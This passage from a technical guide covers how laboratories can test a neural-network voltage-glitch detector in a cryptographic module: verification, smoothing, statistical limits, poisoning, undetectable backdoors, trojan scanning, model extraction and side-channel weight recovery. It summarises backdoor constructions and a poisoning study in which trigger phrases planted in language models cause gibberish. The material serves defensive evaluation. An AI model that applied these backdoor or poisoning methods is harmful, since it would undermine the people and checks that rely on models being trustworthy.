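- An "if-then" claim requires the output to stay in a given range when the inputs do. For the module, the claim could be that if any reading falls below 1.08 volts or rises above 1.32, the alarm goes off. A proof would show that the network is at least as strict as the written rule it replaced. A counterexample, such as a supply that sinks slowly to 1.0 volts, would be a good reason to put the rule back.
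- A monotonicity claim requires the output to move in one direction when an input does. If a deeper dip never lowers the voltage network's score, a laboratory that has tested the shallowest harmful glitch of a given shape doesn't need to test the deeper ones.
- A robustness claim requires the output to stay nearly the same when a few inputs change. For normal windows, this would mean that small ripples never set off the alarm.

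The second claim compares two runs of the same network. The contest's original specification language couldn't express such comparisons in general, but its new version, VNN-LIB 2.0, can. The new version should also let a vendor state how much a retrained network may differ from the old one.

None of these claims includes a glitch generator. A laboratory could add one by using a method from several other benchmarks, which place an additional network in front of the one under test. In one benchmark, the added network turns five numbers into a camera image of a car at a given distance, so the verifier searches over five numbers instead of thousands of pixels. For the module, the added network would turn generator settings into sensor readings. The proof would then cover every setting in $U$, but only to the extent that the added network matches the real circuit. The laboratory would still have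 to measure that match on hardware, and a small error near the threshold could hide a successful attack.

A proof can also be wrong because the verifier has a flaw. Talluri reports that SoundnessBench exposed bugs in three established tools. Rounding causes subtler errors, since a verifier may reason about exact numbers while the module's firmware rounds at every step. The 2026 contest replays each counterexample in a fixed software environment, and one that holds only within a tolerance of 0.0001 can't overrule another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues admit that this settles the matter for the contest but not for every implementation. A validation laboratory has an easier job because it only has to test one implementation. It can replay counterexamples in the module's own firmware and ask for proofs with a safety margin larger than the worst rounding error. Running two unrelated verifiers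 would catch some of the verifiers' bugs.

Larger networks are harder to verify. One 2026 benchmark uses image classifiers trained to be easy to verify. On a standard set of small photographs, the best of these classified 83.54% to 85.37% of ordinary images correctly. For the network that scored 83.54%, α,β-CROWN certified 66.04% of images against changes of up to 2 brightness levels out of 255 per pixel. A network of the same design, trained for changes of up to 8 levels, classified 57.19% of ordinary images correctly, with 35.49% certified against changes of that size. Across all six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 verification questions were unresolved after 1,000 seconds each. A fingerprint matcher that uses a neural network would probably be similarly hard to verify. In addition, no formula describes the set of images that a rubber finger can produce, so a proof about small pixel changes would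 have little bearing on the attack that matters.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a weaker guarantee, but it works for networks of any size because it uses only their outputs. Talluri credits it to Cohen and colleagues. The detector adds random noise to its input many times, classifies each noisy copy and chooses the majority result. If the majority is large, a small change to the input can't overturn it.

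Let $p$ be the probability that the network flags a noisy copy of a window, and let the noise on each reading follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\eta$. In the worst case, the boundary between "attack" and "normal" is a flat surface, and an attacker who moves the window a distance $d$ straight towards it lowers the probability to

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{d}{\eta}\right)$$

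where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The majority holds as long as this stays above one half, so the certified radius is

$$R = \eta\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Suppose the noise is 10 millivolts and the laboratory establishes that $p$ is at least 0.99. Then $\Phi^{-1}(0.99) \approx 2.33$, and $R$ is about 23 millivolts. This is the total distance across all 64 readings, so it covers a change of 23 millivolts to one reading, or of only 2.9 millivolts to every reading at once. $R$ grows slowly with more samples. If the network flags all of 1,000 noisy copies, the laboratory can claim an $R$ of about 27 millivolts with 95% confidence, and if it flags all of 100,000, about 40 millivolts.

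A thief can move the voltage by hundreds of millivolts. Adding more noise would give a larger radius, but the noise would soon obscure the signal. A radius of 120 millivolts, the distance from the normal 1.2 volts to either written limit, would need noise of about 52 millivolts when $p$ is 0.99. Nearly three-quarters of the noisy windows would then contain at least one reading outside those limits, even with a perfectly steady supply.

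The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed detector, so the module would have to do the voting itself. With 1,000 copies for each decision and 1,000 decisions a second, it would run the network a million times a second, which takes about a billion multiplications. For the voltage network, exact verification takes less computation and gives a stronger guarantee. Smoothing makes more sense for a large model that faces small disturbances and has more time for each decision, but few attacks on a cryptographic module fit those conditions.

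### ISO/IEC 24029

One international series covers this kind of testing for neural networks in general. Part 1, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), is a technical report that surveys existing methods. Part 2, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods to prove robustness properties. Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), covers statistical methods and is still a draft. ISO/IEC sent this draft to national standards bodies for a vote, and in June 2026 it listed the voting as closed but had not published the standard.

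Several of the draft's requirements would suit the voltage network. The organisation must describe the domain of use and specify the disturbances the system should withstand. It must set and justify its thresholds before the final assessment, which stops a vendor from choosing a pass mark after seeing the results. Testers must examine disturbances separately where possible and in meaningful combinations, so a glitch on a cold or aged chip would be a natural test. The draft also calls for a new assessment when the network moves to different hardware or arithmetic. A vendor who trained the network on a workstation and then compressed it to eight-bit numbers for the module would have to consider the compression's effect.

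The draft is weaker on attackers. Its two-sentence subclause on measuring adversarial robustness suggests counting wrong classifications under a fixed maximum disturbance, and names projected gradient descent and a simpler, one-step gradient method as ways to produce them. The draft doesn't require an adaptive attack, and elsewhere it describes adversarial inputs as slight changes, which doesn't suit a power supply.

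One of the draft's pass criteria could also be misleading. Under the performance-drop method, a network is robust if its performance under disturbance is close enough to its normal performance. A detector that misses 40% of ordinary glitches and 41% of crafted ones would do well on that measure. A laboratory would also need an absolute limit on the miss rate, but the draft contains no numerical pass marks for any application.

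### What a clean result proves

Suppose the laboratory tries 3,000 glitches and the network catches them all. The $3/n$ rule used earlier for clean recordings then gives an upper limit of about 0.1% on the miss rate, with 95% confidence. One miss would raise the limit to about 0.16%, and two to 0.21%.

The trials must be independent, but in a laboratory they often aren't. Repeating one glitch 3,000 times is close to testing it once. Testing 100 glitches on each of 30 modules doesn't count as 3,000 trials either if the modules differ. A manufacturing variation that ruined the detector in some modules would show up in all 100 trials on a module or in none, so the laboratory has only 30 trials for detecting it. If all 30 modules pass, up to about 10% of the production run could still be faulty.

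The figure also applies only to attacks drawn in the same way as the test glitches. Even with such attacks, a thief with his own module would need only about 1,000 tries on average, at a 0.1% miss rate, to find a glitch that the network misses. At ten seconds each, this takes less than three hours. The glitch would also have to produce a faulty signature, but once he had one that did both, he could reuse it on the stolen module. If he searched for glitches instead of drawing them at random, the 0.1% figure could not be used to estimate his chances.

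The report should therefore present the results of the random trials and the adaptive search separately. The random trials support a miss rate with a confidence limit. The adaptive search supports a statement such as "two testers found no successful glitch in 120,000 trials over two weeks, with full knowledge of the design". That statement can't be converted into a probability, because each trial depended on the ones before it.

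Statistical testing is better suited to measuring false alarms, because nobody chooses the inputs in normal operation. But the component makes so many decisions that a limit of one false erasure in ten years allows only about 3 false alarms per trillion decisions. To support a claim that the component meets this limit by direct sampling, the laboratory would need the 30 years of alarm-free testing on one module mentioned earlier, or about 47 years if one false alarm occurred during the test.

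The earlier figure of an erasure every 17 minutes, at a false alarm rate of one in a million, assumes that false alarms occur singly. But successive windows share 31 of their 32 pairs of readings, so one odd event could trigger up to 32 alarms in a row, and only the first would do harm, by erasing the keys. If every false alarm came in a run of 32, the same rate would mean an erasure about every nine hours. A laboratory should therefore count erasures per year of operation, which are what the owner cares about, and leave the rate per decision to the engineers. The 30-year figure is the same either way.

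Faster methods exist, but each replaces some testing with an assumption. The draft of Part 3 mentions multi-level splitting, which breaks a rare event into a chain of less rare ones. The tester finds how often the score exceeds a low level, then generates many more windows like the ones that did and finds how often those exceed a higher level, and so on up to the alarm threshold. If one window in ten gets past each level, 12 levels are enough to reach a probability of one in a trillion, with perhaps 1,000 windows at each. But the windows come from a model of the normal supply, and nobody has a trillion real windows to check the model against. ISO/IEC calls such methods "not sound", meaning that they give no guarantee, though they can find counterexamples.

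Formal verification can also help here. If a verifier proves that no window with all its readings between 1.15 and 1.25 volts sets off the alarm, the laboratory no longer has to estimate the network's false alarm rate within that range. It only has to find out how often a normal supply leaves the range. These departures are also rare, but they are caused by things like capacitors, motors and lightning, which electrical engineers understand much better than the network's 1,057 fitted parameters.

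The vendor could also change the design so that the module erases its keys only when a second detector agrees. If each detector has a false alarm rate of one in a million and the two are independent, they would both be wrong about once in a trillion decisions, which is within the target. Showing a rate of one in a million would take about 50 minutes of operation without a false alarm if every window were independent, and about a day if the laboratory counts only windows that don't overlap. Requiring both detectors to agree would raise the miss rate, because a thief would have to fool only one of them. Their independence is also doubtful, since a nearby lightning strike would disturb both at once, and confirming it by direct testing would take the same 30 years.

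## Can testing find poisoned training data or a planted backdoor?

The searches and proofs described so far are meant to find accidental mistakes in a network. Someone who helped make the network could also plant a mistake deliberately, by poisoning its training data or building in a backdoor. Tests can find the cruder kinds, but cryptographers have proved that for some kinds of model, no practical test can find a well-made backdoor. A laboratory therefore also needs evidence about how the vendor trained the model.

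### How poisoning works

Given $N$ recorded windows $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, training tries to minimise the average error

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(s(x_i),\, y_i)$$

where $\ell$ is the penalty for giving window $x_i$ the score $s(x_i)$. Whoever controls some of the windows or labels therefore has some control over the parameters.

The simplest way to poison training data is label flipping. If a dishonest supplier relabels shallow glitches as normal, the voltage network will tend to miss shallow glitches, and an accuracy test on clean recordings should reveal it. A trigger is harder to notice. The supplier's employee mentioned earlier labels glitches as normal only when a particular ripple comes just before them. If no clean recording contains the ripple, nothing in the data contradicts the false labels.

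One of the 16 entries of $h$ may then become a ripple detector. Suppose it is 0 on ordinary windows and 5 when the ripple is present, and its weight in $v$ is −2. The ripple lowers $z$ by 10, so a glitch that would have given a $z$ of 8 gives −2, below the 2.20 needed for an alarm. The entry stays at 0 on clean recordings, so the network's accuracy on them is unaffected.

Poisoned data or a backdoor could enter a module in several ways:

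- The vendor may buy a trained network or download one from a public repository. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, report that researchers found more than 100 malicious models on the repository Hugging Face in early 2024. Those files could run malware when someone loaded them, which would endanger the vendor's build computers as well as the module.
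- A contractor may do the training. The contractor then controls the code, the parameters and the random numbers that training starts from.
- The vendor may collect voltage recordings from customers' modules to learn what a normal supply looks like. An attacker who owns one such module can glitch it after playing the ripple. If the vendor assumes that customers' modules are not under attack, it will label these recordings as normal without any further effort from the attacker.
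- Someone has to convert the trained network to the eight-bit numbers that a small chip uses. Smith and Ingram cite research on image and language models in which malicious behaviour appeared only after this conversion. A laboratory should therefore test the converted parameters.

### How many poisoned examples are enough?

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish, to train the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

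The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models needed no more poisoned documents than the smallest, although they trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. In a separate experiment on a 6.9-billion-parameter model, further training on clean text slowly weakened a similar backdoor.

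The figure of 250 doesn't carry over to the voltage network, which could need 10 poisoned windows or 10,000. The smallest model in the experiment had about 570,000 times as many parameters. A large language model can memorise a rare phrase without disturbing anything else, whereas the voltage network would have to give up part of its 16 hidden entries to learn a trigger. A trigger phrase need never occur in clean text, but a ripple may resemble ordinary supply noise. The clean windows would then counteract the poisoned ones, and the proportion of poison might matter after all.

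A laboratory could find out by planting different numbers of ripple windows in the training data and retraining each time, which takes little computing time for such a small network. A tiny share of bad data can probably be enough here too. If a vendor states that 99.9% of its recordings come from trusted sources, a set of 100,000 windows could still contain 100 poisoned ones.

Checking a sample of the data helps if the inspector can recognise poison. With 250 poisoned windows among 100,000, a random sample of 1,000 would contain none of them about 8% of the time. For the vendor's own recordings, a program can compare every label with the glitch generator's log, so sampling is unnecessary. Recordings from customers' modules have no such log, and a dishonest supplier could falsify a log.

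### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A contractor who trains the network can do more than a supplier who only provides data. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, studied a customer who pays an untrusted company to train a classifier. Honest training produces a classifier $h$. The dishonest company instead produces a classifier $\tilde h$ and a secret key, with which it can slightly change any input so that $\tilde h$ reverses its decision. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test $A$ satisfies

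$$\big|\Pr[A(h)=1] - \Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]\big| \le \text{negl}(n)$$

Here $n$ measures the problem's size, and $\text{negl}(n)$ shrinks faster than one divided by any fixed power of $n$. An efficient test has a running time that grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. In other words, no efficient test does noticeably better than a coin toss at telling the two classifiers apart.

The definition has a black-box version, in which the tester can only query the classifier, and a stronger white-box version, in which the tester also has every parameter and the training data.

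The black-box construction uses digital signatures and works for any classifier. The company treats part of the input as a message $m$ and the rest as a possible signature $\sigma$ on it. It then adds a signature check to the classifier:

$$\tilde h(m,\sigma) = \begin{cases} -h(m,\sigma) & \text{if } \text{Verify}(\text{public key},\, m,\, \sigma) = \text{true} \\ \phantom{-}h(m,\sigma) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

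To use the backdoor, the company signs $m$ with its private key and replaces $\sigma$ with the signature. The signature can occupy unimportant digits of the input. Anyone else who found an input on which $\tilde h$ and $h$ differ would have forged a signature. An adaptive search does no better than random testing, because an almost correct signature gets the same result as any other wrong one. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones.

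This result assumes only that secure digital signatures exist. Every module that checks signed firmware already relies on that assumption, so a validation laboratory can hardly dispute it. Black-box tests therefore cannot rule out a backdoor.

Inspecting the parameters may still reveal this backdoor, because Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide the signature check. A laboratory that found such a check inside a tamper alarm could reject the module without working out the trigger.

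Their white-box construction has nothing like that to find. It applies to random Fourier features, a method in which the first layer of the network consists of random numbers that training never changes. The classifier is

$$h(x) = \text{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x + b_i)\big)\Big)$$

and training fits only the weights $w_i$. An honest company draws the numbers in each $g_i$ from a normal distribution. The dishonest one picks a secret key $k$ and draws them so that each $g_i \cdot k$ is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $k$ to any input then shifts every cosine by half a turn:

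$$\cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot(x+k)+b_i)\big) \approx -\cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)\big)$$

Every term changes sign, so the decision does too. Telling these $g_i$ from honest random numbers is the Continuous Learning With Errors problem, which is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Lattice problems also underlie new encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers. The company can follow the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tamper only with the random numbers, which still pass every efficient statistical test, as a good cipher's output does.

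Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of $\max(0,\cdot)$ units, again with a random first layer. It relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern hidden in a few of many noisy dimensions. Full access to the parameters doesn't help a tester detect the backdoor in these kinds of model. Even if a training method produced perfectly robust classifiers, a dishonest company could deliver one that no efficient test could distinguish from them, even though every input could be changed slightly to reverse the decision.

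### Does this apply to a small sensor network?

The voltage network resembles the last construction, with 64 inputs and one hidden layer of the same kind, but its training also adjusts the first layer, so the proof doesn't cover it. More importantly, the theorem describes how fast the work grows as models get larger, and it doesn't protect a backdoor in a network with only 65,536 combinations of active hidden entries. A verifier that checks them all will find any window that gets past the alarm, whether or not someone planted it, provided the permitted set includes the trigger. If the laboratory assumes a quiet supply before each glitch, the ripple falls outside that set.

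The signature backdoor would hardly fit in the voltage network either. The signature check that Goldwasser and colleagues build as a neural network has four layers, while the voltage network has two. The 64 voltage readings hold 512 bits, just enough for a signature in the common Ed25519 scheme and nothing else. A thief would also have to set those readings exactly through a noisy power supply. A model that screens signing requests would be a much better target, because a remote caller can choose every bit of a key's name.

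The Fourier backdoor, at least, is easy to build. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built it with ordinary Python libraries in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*. Their main example had 64 inputs, like the voltage network, but 1,200 random features. The backdoored model classified 68.8% of ordinary inputs correctly, compared with 68.4% for a clean one. The real key reversed 86.9% of decisions, and better settings raised this to 99.8%. A random fake key reversed about half, no better than chance.

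None of the statistical tests that Collins and colleagues ran found a significant difference between the backdoored and clean models, but this is weak evidence that a laboratory would fail to detect the backdoor. They checked that the tests gave no false positives on two clean models, but didn't check whether the tests could detect a crude backdoor. The tests also didn't try to recover the key, which in this example involved only ten of the 64 inputs. Collins and colleagues caution that nobody has shown the underlying problem to be hard at these sizes.

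Some newer constructions cover deeper networks. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, describe one that even a tester with unlimited computing power could not reliably detect. It makes two quite different inputs produce nearly the same output, which could be dangerous in a fingerprint matcher. The first layer must be random, fixed and much narrower than the input. If it reduces $n$ inputs to $m$ numbers, the key holder's guaranteed advantage over everyone else grows roughly as

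$$\frac{2^{n/m}}{\sqrt{nm}}$$

For the voltage network, which has 64 inputs and 16 hidden entries, this comes to 0.5, which is no advantage. The network also does not meet other conditions of the proof, because its first layer is trained and its output is a single score.

Bogdanov and colleagues report that someone without the key to the Fourier backdoor can efficiently find changes to the input that work even better than those made with the key. A laboratory might therefore reject such a model after an ordinary evasion test, without knowing that it contained a backdoor. The laboratory could not catch the signature backdoor this way.

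The theorems also assume that the attacker controls the training or at least its random numbers. An owner who feeds bad recordings to the vendor has much less power. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that backdoors made by poisoning alone would usually leave detectable traces, so scanning is more useful against a dishonest data supplier than against a skilled contractor.

### Scanning a finished network

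The largest public scanning effort was TrojAI, which IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started in 2020. According to its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), two methods worked best.

Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the parameters. It is fast and works best on small models when the tester has a reference set of similar ones. A laboratory could easily train 500 clean and 500 poisoned voltage networks and fit a detector to tell them apart. The detector would need to ignore the order of the 16 hidden entries, because they can be arranged in about 21 trillion ways without changing what the network computes. It would also learn to detect only the kinds of backdoor that the laboratory thought to plant.

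Trigger inversion works backwards from the network's behaviour and was arguably the more successful method in TrojAI's tests. For the voltage network, the tester would look for one small change $\delta$ that silences the alarm on most recorded glitches:

$$\text{find a small } \delta \text{ such that } z(x_i+\delta) \le \ln\frac{t}{1-t} \text{ for most glitches } x_i$$

This test is stricter than an evasion search, which has to defeat the alarm on only one glitch. The tester also has to decide how small a trigger must be to count as suspicious. The scanner Neural Cleanse compares the triggers it finds for each possible output and flags the outlier. The voltage network has only two outputs, too few to identify an outlier, so the tester would have to compare its triggers with those found in clean reference networks.

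The programme also found "natural" trojans, which nobody planted. For example, if the vendor's engineers recorded most of the normal windows but none of the glitches while a cooling fan was running, the network might learn to treat the fan's ripple as a sign of normal operation. A scan can't show who was responsible for a trojan, but a thief could exploit either kind, so a laboratory should reject the network in both cases.

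Larger models are harder to scan. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in trained image classifiers by adding a faint pattern to some parameters and covering it with random noise. Three scanners, including Neural Cleanse, had an average advantage of 0.12, where guessing scores 0. The proof of undetectability, which again assumes that sparse PCA is hard, compares the backdoored classifier with a clean one with similar noise added. An honest supplier would have little reason to add noise, and accuracy fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, so a laboratory with the original parameters should notice the change.

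Nobody has a precise mathematical description of what clean parameters look like in ordinary trained networks. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) gives this as a likely obstacle to proving that its backdoor is undetectable, even though the scanners it tested were ineffective.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A laboratory doesn't have to detect a backdoor if the vendor can remove any that might be there. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, adapted an old method for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program $P$ adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo $n$, but gives wrong answers on some inputs. To compute $x+y$, the user picks a random number $u$ and computes

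$$(x+u) + (y-u)$$

using $P$ for each step. Someone who corrupted the answer for a particular $x$ and $y$ gains nothing, because the program sees only randomised inputs. Repeating this with new values of $u$ and taking the majority answer makes an error very unlikely.

The 2024 paper proves similar results for models when the correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain simple functions of yes-or-no inputs. The security assumption is about the task, which the attacker doesn't control, so it holds however malicious the model is. But there is no particular reason to think "is this window an attack?" is close to any of these functions. The basic method for linear functions also amplifies errors. With 64 inputs, the original model must be accurate to about 0.00008 on most inputs to guarantee a corrected answer within 0.1.

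Other kinds of repair offer less assurance. Further training on clean data weakened the language-model backdoor, but Choudhary and colleagues got inconsistent results with this method. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) show how to convert any network into an equivalent one that standard training can't change, though the conversion adds a layer that a laboratory could notice. Randomised smoothing removes only backdoors whose triggers are small compared with the noise it adds. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is still an unsolved problem.

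The 2024 paper notes that anyone with enough clean data can train a new model, and that a removal method is useful only if it takes fewer resources than doing so. A network with 1,057 parameters takes so little compute to train that replacing it is the obvious remedy.

### Evidence about how the vendor trained the network

If tests of the finished network can't determine whether someone tampered with it, a laboratory can examine how it was made. The table shows how effective four kinds of evidence are against four kinds of tampering. The last two columns assume that the module uses the newly trained network.

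| Tampering | Signed model file | Exact rerun with the vendor's random seed | Retraining with the laboratory's seed | Retraining on the laboratory's own data and seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone replaces the file after signing | Exposes it | Exposes it | Removes it | Removes it |
| A developer edits the parameters before signing | No help | Exposes it | Removes it | Removes it |
| A contractor rigs the random numbers | No help | No help | Removes it | Removes it |
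| A supplier poisons the recordings | No help | No help | No help | Removes it |

Smith and Ingram recommend digital signatures or checksums for purchased models. Like the firmware check, a signature reveals only changes made after signing, so a dishonest supplier can sign a backdoored model. Data provenance records have the same limitation. If the equipment signs each recording it makes, the laboratory can trace a bad batch to its source and remove it. However, an attacker who glitches a genuine module still gets a genuine signature on the recording.

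An exact rerun proves that the parameters came from the stated data, code and random seed, the number from which the software generates all its random numbers. Computers that add numbers in a different order can get slightly different results, so the vendor has to fix the order of the arithmetic and the software versions. That should be easy for the voltage network, which could train on a single processor core. The rerun should include the conversion to eight-bit numbers. The laboratory also has to review the training code or write its own, because a rerun would reproduce the effect of any malicious instruction in the vendor's code.

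The Fourier backdoor would survive an exact rerun, since the rerun repeats the rigged random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) therefore say that whoever checks the training must supply the randomness or have proof that it was honest. The laboratory could choose the seed after the vendor submits the final data and code, so that the vendor can't adjust the data to suit the seed. If neither side trusts the other, each can commit to a secret number, and the seed can combine the two. The laboratory should also limit and record retries, because a vendor that could train 1,000 networks and submit only one could choose the network whose blind spot was most useful to it.

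Retraining is less useful if the laboratory only compares its network with the vendor's. Two honestly trained networks can disagree on many individual inputs, and Collins and colleagues left out this comparison because two clean Fourier models would have failed it. Agreement on a set of test windows wouldn't rule out a backdoor either, as the signature construction shows. Putting the laboratory's network in the module is the stronger option, but that network still has to pass the evasion tests because clean training produces accidental mistakes too.

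International guidance on this kind of evidence is at a very early stage. The website of the UN's telecommunications agency lists a proposal from India's Department of Telecommunications for "Security Guidelines for AI Model Verification: Provenance, Integrity and Validation" (provisional number X.SG-AMV), submitted for a meeting on 7 September 2026 (ITU, 2026). The proposal only asks to start work on the document, so it gives laboratories no requirement to test against.

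Recording new data removes the supplier's influence, but it is the most expensive option. The laboratory would need its own modules and glitching equipment, and weeks of recordings under different conditions. It would also be helping to develop a product it is supposed to judge independently, so a second laboratory might have to do the retraining. For a fingerprint matcher, the laboratory would need prints from thousands of people, each of whom would have to consent.

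## Can the component leak secrets or be altered by physical attack?

Retraining on clean data can produce a network without a backdoor, but an attacker who obtains a module can still attack that network. He might copy its parameters, use them to learn about keys, or change them in memory. The laboratory has to decide which of these attacks matter, and that depends on whether the parameters are secret.

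### Copying a network through its outputs

The voltage network uses the function $\max(0,\cdot)$, so its output consists of flat pieces joined at bends. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, showed that these bends reveal the parameters. Suppose an attacker can see $z$ and has found a window $x$ at which entry $j$ of $h$ is just about to switch on. He raises reading $i$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$, lowers it by the same amount, and computes

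$$z(x+\varepsilon e_i) + z(x-\varepsilon e_i) - 2z(x) = \varepsilon\, v_j\, |W_{ji}|$$

where $e_i$ changes only reading $i$. The other 15 entries cancel out because each is either off or changing in a straight line. Repeating this for all 64 readings gives row $j$ of $W$, apart from a common factor and the signs, and changing two readings together settles the relative signs. Once the attacker has one bend for each of the 16 entries, 2,064 queries are enough for the sizes of all 1,024 numbers in $W$.

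Carlini and colleagues copied a network with about 100,000 parameters in under an hour, using about 3 million queries. They assumed that the attacker knows the network's layout, can submit any numbers as input, and sees the full output, computed in 64-bit arithmetic. For larger networks, their method could take exponential time. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) reduced this to polynomial time and applied the improved attack to a network with about 1.2 million parameters. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations*, Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues (2026) report that a vendor can't prevent extraction by choosing a smoother activation function than $\max(0,\cdot)$ or by keeping the function secret.

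A thief who has the invented module sees only whether it erased its keys, which reveals much less than $z$ would. In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) copied small image classifiers using only the final label. The classifiers had four or six hidden layers of 16 entries each, and the copies agreed with the originals on more than 98% of random inputs. The attacks took about 5 billion to 106 billion queries.

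At ten seconds per glitch, 5 billion trials would take about 1,700 years. The voltage network is smaller than those classifiers and might need fewer trials, but even a thousandth as many would take 20 months. A glitch generator also can't make the tiny, exact changes the method needs. A model that screens signing requests would be more exposed. At 1,000 requests a second, 5 billion queries would take about two months. Limiting requests to ten a second would increase this to 17 years.

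The thief also doesn't need an exact copy. The rough substitute described earlier, trained on 10,000 measured glitches, may be good enough for him to search for mistakes without erasing any keys.

The laboratory should therefore list every output that reveals more than the decision, such as a maintenance log that records the score. It should then give a tester a fixed number of queries through the module's ordinary interfaces. The tester builds the best possible copy of the component, searches the copy for evasive inputs and tries them on the module. The laboratory should judge the copy by how many of these inputs also work on the module, because a copy that agrees with the component on 98% of random windows could be wrong about the few near the threshold.

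### Reading the parameters from power and radio emissions

A chip uses slightly more power when more bits in its registers change. To compute $Wx$, a simple processor multiplies each reading $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds the product to a running total:

$$T_{i+1} = T_i + w_i x_i$$

An attacker who knows the readings can guess $w_i$, predict how many bits change between $T_i$ and $T_{i+1}$, and compare the predictions with thousands of recordings of the chip's power consumption or electromagnetic emissions. An eight-bit weight has only 256 possible values, and the right one should correlate best with the recordings. The attacker then repeats the process for the next weight. This method, called correlation power analysis, is a standard way to recover cipher keys.

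In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) attacked a commercial product, NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for running AI in robots and similar devices. They placed a probe at the surface of the chip while it ran a two-layer network with eight-bit weights, and recovered all 288 weights in the first layer. The paper gives the average number of recordings needed as 100,000 in one sentence and 300,000 in another. For one weight, combining three signals from the same recording reduced the number to just over 10,000. They also detected emissions from a desktop graphics card through glass from 100 cm away, though detecting a signal is much easier than recovering a whole network from it.

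The researchers who attacked the Jetson could choose the network's inputs, which a thief might not be able to do. Each hardware result depended on four weights, so they set three of the four inputs to zero to isolate one weight. An attacker can't do that when the inputs are voltage readings from a chip that has to keep running. But a small processor that handles one multiplication at a time adds only one unknown weight per step, so the attacker doesn't need zeros. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (2026) reports that Maji and colleagues retrieved networks from several microcontrollers through their power consumption. The network's layout is also hard to keep secret, since *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) describes attackers identifying the types of layers from patterns in the recordings.

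*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) offers the best evidence that such attacks are harder than they look. The paper first simulated recordings without noise, which favours the attacker. Recovering an AES key took fewer than ten recordings, but copying even a simple network exactly could take more than 150,000. With noise added at a level estimated from an earlier attack on real hardware, 12.24 million recordings yielded only 33.9% of the weights in the first layer of an image classifier and 1.74% of those in the second.

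Most of these difficulties don't apply to the voltage network. Networks usually compute with floating-point numbers, where rounding makes different weight guesses produce the same running total, but the voltage network uses eight-bit whole numbers. Qaiss and colleagues say that whole-number arithmetic may be easier to attack. The data in deeper layers also vary too little to separate the guesses, but the voltage network has only one hidden layer. The module runs the network 1,000 times a second, so 300,000 recordings would take five minutes and 12.24 million would take less than three and a half hours. A vendor shouldn't cite this paper as evidence that the voltage network's parameters are safe.

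Approximate copies also take much less effort to make. In the noise-free simulation, 5,000 recordings were enough to make a working copy of an eight-layer classifier. Even copying only the first few layers and retraining the rest produced better evasive inputs than training a substitute from scratch.

### Keys in the training data

An attacker who has the parameters may also learn something about the training data. Carlini and colleagues mention that such an attacker can reconstruct recognisable faces from a face-recognition model and extract credit card numbers from a language model trained on text containing them.

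Even the voltage network's recordings can carry information about keys, because a chip's voltage depends partly on its calculations, which depend on its keys. If the engineers made every recording while the module signed with the same key, the network could learn voltage patterns specific to that key. Its parameters hold 8,456 bits, more than enough for a 256-bit key, but the network is unlikely to store the key itself because it trains on thousands of windows. No published experiment seems to have tested a fault detector for this kind of leak.

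A key revealed by the network's parameters matters only if somebody uses that key. The vendor's engineers can load a fresh random key before each recording and erase it afterwards, so the parameters can reveal only keys that protect nothing. The laboratory could accept a log of this procedure as evidence. The risk is greater if the vendor collects recordings from customers' modules, or if the module keeps adjusting its network while in service, because the adjusted parameters might still hold traces of keys the module has erased.

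For those designs, the laboratory could train a network in each round on recordings made with either key A or key B, chosen by a coin toss. It would give the network's parameters to a tester who knows both keys and may train as many networks as he likes, and the tester would have to say which key was used. Over 100 rounds, a tester who guessed would get about 50 right, and would get 65 or more in fewer than one in 500 such sets of rounds. A score of 65 or more would therefore be good evidence of a leak, while a score near 50 would show only that this tester couldn't find one.

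### Flipping bits in the stored parameters

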